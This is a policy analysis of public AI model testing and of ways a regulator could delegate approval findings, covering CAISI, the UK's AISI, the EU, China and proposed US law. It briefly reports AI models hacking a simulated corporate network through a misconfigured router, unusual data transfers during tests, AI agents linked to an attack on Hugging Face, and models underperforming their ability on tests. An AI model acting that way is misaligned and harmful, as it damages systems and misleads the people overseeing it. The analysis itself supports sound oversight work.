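The American tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms at about the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

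By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. The work focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

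In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the job. His successor resigned after a few months. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect.

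The US center had still not resumed publishing by November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

That counterpart, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In October the government promised it another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says its job is to test the most powerful models before release. Microsoft signed a testing agreement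 with it in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. AISI still publishes many of its results.

Government testers can also have accidents. OpenAI disclosed that on 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models. AISI stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A law that required developers to give testers models without safeguards would also have to set security rules for the laboratories that receive them.

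The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since August the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through experts it appoints, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a society-wide risk. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

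The Office has limited means to use these powers. In 2025 it had a little over 125 staff for the whole Act, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organisations that would help it test models. The EU could therefore end up delegating much of its public testing to private contractors.

Public testers from the UK, the US, the EU and seven other countries compare methods through an international network, which finished its first guidance for outside evaluators this summer. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities, make results comparable and keep records. Each government still decides which results are acceptable.

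### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June gave security agencies the leading role in a new American testing scheme. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
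2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
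4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The length of access was contentious. A draft in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

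The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported a White House official as saying that they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps.

The developer of a model that crosses the threshold has no duty to delay or change it. Because the model has no requirement to meet, the NSA director's decision is not a finding of compliance in the FAA's sense.

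Participation is formally voluntary, but TechTarget doubts that it will feel voluntary to companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. The Pentagon had already shown that it could penalize companies that displeased it when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons. A developer that wants government business might well hand over its models on request.

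CAISI has no defined role in this process. The order requires the security agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the head of CAISI's parent institute. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, Hindustan Times reported, and OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's power.

### A standard nobody outside can read

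The NSA director's double role, to which the Federation of American Scientists objected, is not unusual, since the FAA also writes aviation rules and determines compliance with them. The secrecy of the benchmark is a greater difficulty. The FAA publishes its rules after public comment, so manufacturers can read them before designing an aircraft. An AI developer can check whether the classified benchmark measures hacking ability well only to the extent that the agencies share their assessments.

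Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the government's records on the framework and sued for them. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness would prevent.

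Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and the questions might reveal weaknesses that the NSA knows how to exploit. But these reasons apply only to the questions, so the government could still publish a description of the abilities that make a model "covered" and say how often it has applied the label.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models, as intermediaries between the developers and the NSA. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre, do research for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff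 with security clearances, who are not civil servants and so are not bound by federal pay scales. Like the aviation designees who can only recommend approval, the centres would leave the final decision to government officials, as private assessors of cloud services for federal use do.

This would add a second opinion, but not a very independent one. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors most of the centres Liu names, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a centre would have no reason to please OpenAI, but it might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed. Liu's other proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, is easier to carry out. Companies outside the process currently cannot know those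 criteria.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI's work shows what a well-funded public tester can do. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had.

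Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and computers, for corporate work, management and research, with protections that included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. Unlike the builders of earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the model to find.

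Each model started on a computer attached to the network, with no login. AISI told it only the objective, which was to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account. An attacker can use this scrambled form to take control of the system. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

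| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

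AISI had also misconfigured one of the network's routers, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The models used this to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, a step AISI had meant them to complete. The result therefore shows what the models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, but not how often they would have gained one themselves. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

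The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder or responding to one. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment found on most company networks. Some of these omissions made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, since attackers often get in through old equipment and careless users.

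AISI thinks the results understate what the models can do, because they could do better with a bigger budget, better surrounding software or a human helper. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

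The test took months to build, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost only about $2,000 at the median price. A second team could easily repeat the finding if AISI gave it the network. Two models pass the test every time, so it can no longer show whether the next model is better, and AISI already needs a harder one.

### When the tester agrees with the developer

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework, on 1 September, and it released the model two days later. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the rating for both models.

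Although AISI's result only confirms what OpenAI had already admitted, it makes OpenAI's rating much easier to believe. OpenAI could have been wrong, or have had reasons to exaggerate, since a reputation for unusual skill helps to sell a model. The earlier outside evidence was also less alarming. Irregular, the private security evaluator, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it had observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result does not strictly contradict this, because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have.

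Who confirms a rating also affects how people respond to it. Based on AISI's result, the NCSC advised British organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. The NCSC expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the leading models by four to six months. People who run hospitals and banks would probably have taken a company's own warning about its product less seriously.

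For a regulator deciding on approval, though, AISI confirmed the less important half of OpenAI's case. OpenAI released a model it considered dangerous because it believed the safeguards would prevent misuse, so an approval would have to rest on a finding about the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards disabled, so its result does not show whether they work.

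Published results would also have to come sooner. AISI released its own almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. A public tester may share its findings privately with the developer before publishing, which can improve the product, but until AISI published, customers and legislators had only OpenAI's own claims to rely on.

### Registration in China

China comes closer than the United States or Europe to approving AI services before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had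 registered. A product that only uses an already registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

The company produces the evidence. Technical guidance issued in February 2024, which the government turned into a national standard that took effect in November 2025, lets a provider assess itself or commission someone else to do it. The 2024 guidance required the assessment to mark each clause as met, not met or not applicable. A self-assessment had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the assessment and its legal part. They sign for the company, so they are not designees. The CAC receives their report as a showing of compliance and makes the finding itself.

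The standard sets pass marks, which Western safety frameworks mostly lack. Under the 2024 guidance, a provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

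Officials can check such figures by asking the model the same questions again. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the CAC's local staff were doing something similar, putting batches of questions to companies' models and reviewing the models' training data. An employee at one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

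The Chinese system is evidence that a state can register hundreds of AI services without building each assessment from scratch. This is possible partly because the assessments cover easier questions. Most of the listed risks concern what a model might say, beginning with political content that the government forbids. The 2024 guidance told developers to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but set no test for these. A trained reader can judge whether an answer is acceptable in a minute or so, while AISI needed five months of preparation to find out whether a model could break into a company. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that its developer uses internally.

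### Pay, politics and access

Public testers compete with AI companies for the same few people. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. AISI has shown that a government can recruit some of them. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a leading developer pays. Burns's case will not have helped CAISI recruit, since he had moved across the country to take the job.

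Besides the models, developers control other things testers need, including computing power, which governments cannot always afford. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will not evaluate those companies' models, so the credits do not in themselves create a conflict of interest, but AISI could face one if it accepted similar help.

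The political risk is greatest in the United States. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. An elected government is entitled to choose its testers' priorities, but the power to withhold their results is harder to defend. Managers at the FAA sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and a tester that cannot publish its findings has even less protection against being overruled.

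Security agencies also focus on some dangers more than others. CAISI concentrates on weapons and hacking, and the June order covers only hacking. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It may overshadow misaligned behaviour too, although AISI does test for that. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, said there is still no standard way to check how safely AI agents act. He gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a test of the final booking would miss.

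Hatheway also objects to CAISI's relationship with developers. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she thinks this role conflicts with judging the industry. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that publish their methods and results. Such institutes would be less subject to political direction, but they would lack security clearances and would need a law to give them access to developers' models.

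A government can test products without approving each one first, as the United States does with cars. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some of them, crashes them and publishes the results. It can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. This works because anyone can buy a car and owners can bring their cars back. A public tester could buy access to a released AI model, but not to one used only inside a company. Nobody can recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

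### Bills in Congress

CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. Tom's Hardware reported in May that legislators had drafted bills to give it a permanent legal basis, but none had passed. Such a law could protect its budget and its right to publish, but would not require any developer to share a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have scientists with security clearances and some of the world's largest computers. Developers of the most computationally demanding models would have to take part and hand over information on request, including the model's weights. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a penalty of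 at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Until Congress acted on the proposal, a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even if it had done badly in the tests.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private assessors instead. A bipartisan draft that circulated in June would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode the state audit requirements before a federal tester had the staff and the legal right to replace them, developers would face less outside checking than they do now. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

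## Safeguards for delegation when experts are scarce

A regulator that had to approve AI models but could not hire enough experts would have to delegate some findings. It could still choose which findings to delegate and to whom, and it would need a way to detect errors in them.

### Where the experts are

Most researchers who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway. Private owners also hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. University researchers therefore often need a corporate partner for their experiments, and she thinks this influences which questions they ask.

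METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator, had 35 staff in August, according to a Business Insider report summarised in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). In October it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading laboratories employed thousands of people, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most laboratory employees do not evaluate models, but METR also has to divide its staff among several companies.

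The main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, not money. Jobera (2026), a job board, listed a METR research post in March at between about $286,000 and $503,000 a year. METR reported in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise enough to grow many times over but could not find enough talented people. If METR cannot fill its posts at those salaries, a regulator offering civil-service pay will find hiring even harder.

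Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers outside the companies often share one capped connection to a model, so they reach the usage limit before they finish. A regulator could get more work out of the same people by ordering developers to provide more capacity. Other limits are harder to remove. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp was asked to build a more difficult hacking test, said that doing it responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

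The supply of experts could also shrink. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as AI companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. The Financial Times reported in September that several staff at the UK's AISI had taken sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026). Its sources blamed the intense schedule of testing unreleased models and fears about the technology.

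Demand for audits is growing, and MLex (2026) expects more rules to follow California's two auditing laws. Such requirements can take effect before there are enough auditors to meet them. Brundage and colleagues want developers, investors and others to pay for regular public estimates of auditing capacity, because asking for more audits than people can do well encourages them to cut corners.

### Independence rules shrink the pool

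If 100 people outside the developers could lead an evaluation, and 40 of them had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year waiting period would exclude those 40. They probably know most about how companies train current models. A second rule, barring evaluators from joining a developer for two years after an audit, would discourage some of the remaining 60 from doing evaluations. These numbers are invented, but any strict rule in a small field reduces the number of available evaluators.

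Share ownership causes a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in a leading AI company, and that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. They would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could still do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor. They concede that a subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor only appeared to be in charge, so they suggest that leads sign their findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

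Limits on the share of income from one client would be harder to adapt. Financial auditors usually treat their independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An evaluator that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent, and there are only about half a dozen such developers. The evaluator would need other work or a higher limit, as Brundage and colleagues think may be necessary. Paying evaluators from a central fund would avoid this problem.

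California's AB 1405 avoids some of the loss of expertise because its 12-month rule covers only people who were responsible for what is being audited. A former security engineer could help audit a company's biology tests a month after leaving it. According to CalMatters, the bill as it stood in June also barred auditors from seeking a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Such a ban excludes very little expertise, because it affects only people who want to work for the company they are judging.

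Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do part of the work. That would enlarge the pool of auditors, but many of the students will later want jobs at the companies they helped audit. The sensible compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the people who sign findings and looser rules to those who run the tests.

### When delegation tends to fail

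Agencies outside aviation also commonly delegate work to the companies they regulate. The US Department of Agriculture lets slaughterhouse employees do part of the inspection of hogs. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, published while the 737 MAX was still grounded, says that such arrangements can work. It names four conditions under which they are likely to go wrong, all of which AI meets: the company has reasons to withhold information, the subject is technically complex, the agency lacks resources, and the company has influence over the agency.

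Brookings thinks the 737 MAX shows that Boeing cut corners even though crashes tend to follow a fault soon and investigators can trace the cause. Some analysts had argued that these conditions leave aircraft makers little reason to hide a fault. The incentive to be open is probably weaker in AI, because if someone used a model's advice to make a weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was. Harm that a model does by itself is easier to trace, as when investigators linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents.

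Technical complexity hampered the FAA because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the agency did. AI poses the further problem that developers themselves lack settled methods for judging their products, so a regulator that delegates to them gets less certainty than the FAA did.

Brookings notes that the FAA struggled to keep engineers because companies like Boeing could pay them more. An AI regulator would face the same problem with a much wider pay gap.

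Industry can influence regulators through politics or careers. Brookings gives the example of Ali Bahrami, who went from the FAA to a trade group that advocated for Boeing and then returned to lead the FAA's aviation safety work. Staff at an AI regulator would have at least as much reason as FAA staff to think about their next job. The AI industry also has political support from President Trump, who recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva.

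Brookings bases its conditions mostly on one case, though it says earlier research broadly agrees with them. It does not claim that delegation always fails under these conditions, and several of them held in aviation for decades while flying became safer. The conditions are still a reason to expect that delegation in AI would need stronger safeguards than the FAA had.

### Which body should run which evaluation

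*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Collecting the evidence corresponds roughly to the showing of compliance, and judging it to the finding. The paper then proposes a three-step logic.

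1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the information is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of audits that involve no sensitive information favours private firms.
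3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For advanced AI, they therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in examining a model's internals for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and test its models with standard sets of questions.

By one estimate, a public body in the United States or the EU would need hundreds of people for this. The estimate scales the number of auditing staff in other fields to the size of the AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion in the United States. Matching staffing levels in aviation would take 600 to 900 people, and matching those for medical devices would take 100 to 200. Matching those for the oversight of company accounts, where private firms do most of the work, would take fewer than 30. These figures are rough,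 and the industry has grown since 2024.

The study records who audits in each industry, but not how well the arrangement works. It also counts aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in judging evidence, although manufacturers' own employees make most of the findings there. Aviation is therefore a poor precedent for large-scale public testing. The three steps are still useful, because a regulator that follows them must give a reason for each finding it delegates.

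### Dividing the findings for one model

Suppose a developer applies for approval of a new model, which it describes as much better at hacking than its predecessor, slightly better at biology and otherwise similar. Employees will use the model internally before customers can buy it. Approval requires 50 findings, which the regulator might divide as follows.

| Who makes the finding | Number | Examples | Reason |
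|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | 10 | What is new about the model; whether it can break into defended networks or help someone make a biological weapon; whether the safeguards hold against skilled attackers; whether the argument that it is not misaligned is sound | A mistake could be catastrophic, some information is classified and no standard test exists |
| Accredited assessors | 24 | Whether the company protects the model from theft; whether staff follow the safety framework; whether reruns reproduce the reported scores; whether the tested version is the one in use | Other industries have methods for such audits, or a second team can repeat the test |
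| Designees on the developer's staff | 16 | Whether training followed its recorded plan; whether the test logs are complete; whether the model still passes routine tests that its predecessor passed | The work requires daily presence, and someone else can check the records later |

The regulator can rely on others for some of the evidence behind the findings it retains. Evidence on misalignment, for example, will come mostly from the developer's staff and from evaluators working inside the company. The regulator still has to judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did when it agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk but not with the company's reasons for it.

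Designees are well suited to checking the training run because outsiders would hardly know where to look. A designee who found a fault like the misplaced penalty in Google's training run would have to report it to the regulator, even if the model passed its tests.

The regulator must make several of its retained findings before employees start using the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reports, because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Findings made just before public release would come too late to prevent that damage.

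The division of work should change as methods improve. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. But an agency should hand over a finding because a reliable test now exists. On the 737 MAX, the FAA instead delegated more as it became comfortable with a design it did not fully understand.

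### Who says what is new?

The whole division of work depends on the developer's description of the model as "much better at hacking, slightly better at biology and otherwise similar". Without falsifying a test, a developer that wanted less scrutiny could call the model a minor update, and the hardest questions would go to its own staff. Boeing achieved something similar when it presented MCAS as an extension of an older system. EASA also starts from the company's account of what is new when it chooses what to examine.

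Stein and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how critical an audit is, which they could do for each kind of audit. But someone still has to establish the facts about a particular model. If the developer does this unchecked, it influences who will judge it before anyone has looked at the evidence. The regulator must therefore make the classification itself, even if it delegates almost everything else.

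To do this, the regulator needs information of its own. It could run the same short set of tests on every model a developer submits and compare the scores with those of the model's predecessor. An AI regulator has an advantage over the FAA because a test costs little to run once it exists, as with AISI's hardest simulated network. If any score jumped sharply, the regulator would take over the related findings from the developer, whatever the developer wrote in the application. The regulator should also see how much computing power the training used and which methods were new, and it should treat any ability or tool missing from the application as novel until it decides otherwise.

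Even with these measures, the regulator would depend on the developer. A test detects only the abilities it is designed to measure, a model may perform below its ability, and the training records come from the company. The classification can also go out of date, as the FAA's understanding of MCAS did when Boeing made the software more powerful. But the regulator could notice a wrong description early enough to change who examines the model.

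Classification would take some of the regulator's best people away from testing, but this is a good use of them because even skilled testers find nothing useful when assigned to the wrong question.

### What random back-checks catch

The regulator also has to check on the 40 findings it has delegated. Suppose it has enough staff to repeat eight of them, a fifth, which is the same share as in the Gujarat experiment. It chooses the eight at random after the finders have finished, so nobody can take extra care over just those eight.

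If exactly one of the 40 findings is wrong, the chance that it is among the eight the regulator repeats is 8 in 40, or 20 percent. If four are wrong, the regulator misses them all only if all four are among the 32 findings it does not repeat. The chance of that is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37, or about 39 percent, so the regulator catches at least one of the four about 61 percent of the time.

| Wrong findings among the 40 | Chance of catching at least one |
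|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 8 | 86% |

Repeating more findings helps much more when there are several errors. The regulator would have to repeat 17 of the 40 findings to have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of four errors. If there were only one error, it would have to repeat 36 for the same chance, and delegation would save almost no work.

These figures hold only if the second team always recognises a wrong finding, which is optimistic for AI. If it recognised only half of the wrong findings whose tests it repeated, the chance of catching a single error would fall to 10 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of four to about 35 percent. Two competent, careful teams may also disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and a regulator should do this before it punishes anyone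 over a failed back-check.

Back-checks can also deter people from cutting corners if the penalty is large enough. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $10 million by releasing a model early based on one careless finding, and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent. A $30 million penalty would cost the developer only $6 million on average, so cheating would still pay. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million, or five times the gain. If the second team recognises only half the errors, the chance of detection falls to 10 percent and the multiple rises to ten.

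If a violation had a 20 percent chance of being detected, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter only violations that gain a company less than $200,000. This calculation leaves out reputational damage, which might deter a company more than the fine. Losing the right to use designees might deter it even more, because every later model would then take longer to approve.

Rechecking a random fifth of findings works well against a team that is often careless. A team that got four findings in 40 wrong on each of three models would have only about a 6 percent chance of escaping detection on all three. But sampling gives little protection against a single critical error. A wrong finding about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would go unnoticed 80 percent of the time, and the regulator might have no later chance to find it. Penalties do not prevent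 honest mistakes either, and the Boeing staff who decided in 2016 that MCAS violated no requirement may well have believed they were right. The regulator should therefore itself make any finding that could hide a catastrophe if wrong, ideally with two teams working separately, and use random back-checks for the rest.

### The other safeguards and their cost in staff

The estimates below are for illustration and assume that six developers each submit four important models a year and that officials work 220 days a year.

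If the regulator approves each designee by name, a company cannot fill the role with lenient or compliant people. The FAA gave up much of this control under the ODA, when Boeing had far more unit members than the agency's engineers could know. AI developers would need far fewer designees. If each of the six developers had 30, and the regulator spent two days vetting each designee and four days a year reviewing each one's work, it would need about five officials. The regulator should also ask candidates about their shares in the developer, and might have to choose designees with small holdings.

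A protected channel to the regulator would give employees a way to report doubts like those of Boeing's engineers, which stayed inside the company. Staff at AI companies have reason to want one. After OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva. The channel should also be open to assessors' employees. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, one draft of AB 1405 would have forbidden auditors to retaliate against staff who reported their own firm to the attorney general. Two or three officials could run the channel, but they would need technical skill, because without it they might not be able to tell a serious warning from a complaint about a colleague.

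Penalties for interference apply to managers who pressure the people making findings. Enforcing them takes investigators and lawyers but very few AI experts, which makes them attractive when experts are scarce. Penalties alone are not enough, since many of Boeing's authorised employees still perceived undue pressure months after the company's settlement with the FAA. Pressure is also hard to detect, so, as with back-checks, deterring it would take a penalty many times what a manager or company gains from it.

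A duty to report design changes would have exposed the redesign of MCAS, if Boeing had complied. For AI, it is hard to decide what to report because developers constantly adjust their filters, tools and models. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certification. A regulator could start with a short list: further training, weaker safeguards, access to new tools, and wider permissions inside the company. Even if each developer sent a notice every week, one official spending half a day on each would need less than a year to read a year's notices. The notices would be of little use, though, unless someone acted on them.

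Reassessing models after updates is by far the most expensive safeguard. It addresses findings that were right at first but are now wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and that lapse or go back for review when those conditions change. If a developer gave an approved model control of its customers' computers, the findings on hacking and misalignment would go back for review, while a finding on how the company stores the model could stand. The regulator should decide which findings still hold, since the 737 MAX was certified as a set of changes to an older aircraft. According to Mondaq, California will let assessors reuse earlier audits done for similar requirements, after they check for gaps. This will save some work, but any mistakes in the reused audits will carry over.

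The assumed developers submit 24 models a year, so the regulator would make 240 retained findings and repeat 192 delegated ones. If each took two people three weeks, the retained findings would occupy about 33 officials and the back-checks about 26. Staff for designees and the protected channel would bring the total to just under 70. But Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat may need up to a dozen auditors. If every retained finding took a dozen people four weeks, the total would rise to almost 300. Making all 50 findings per model itself would take the regulator about 165 people under the first assumption and about 1,300 under the second.

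So delegation could reduce the regulator's staff by more than half, but the regulator would still not be small. In a comment to Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares the six METR researchers at Anthropic with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He thinks the number of embedded evaluators should grow as models become more capable. The regulator's staff should grow too, because the regulator would retain more findings for more capable models.

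Published criteria for withdrawing and restoring delegated authority protect the regulator from pressure to restore it too early and from its own reluctance to restore it at all. The FAA had no such criteria when it had to decide whether Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates again. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its procedures for suspending and terminating the status of independent verification organisations.

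One test for restoring authority would be to have the designees and the regulator judge the same 30 consecutive findings without seeing each other's conclusions. A team that got one finding in ten wrong would match a reliable regulator on all 30 only about 4 percent of the time. A team that got one in 20 wrong would still do so about 21 percent of the time, so the regulator should continue its back-checks afterwards.

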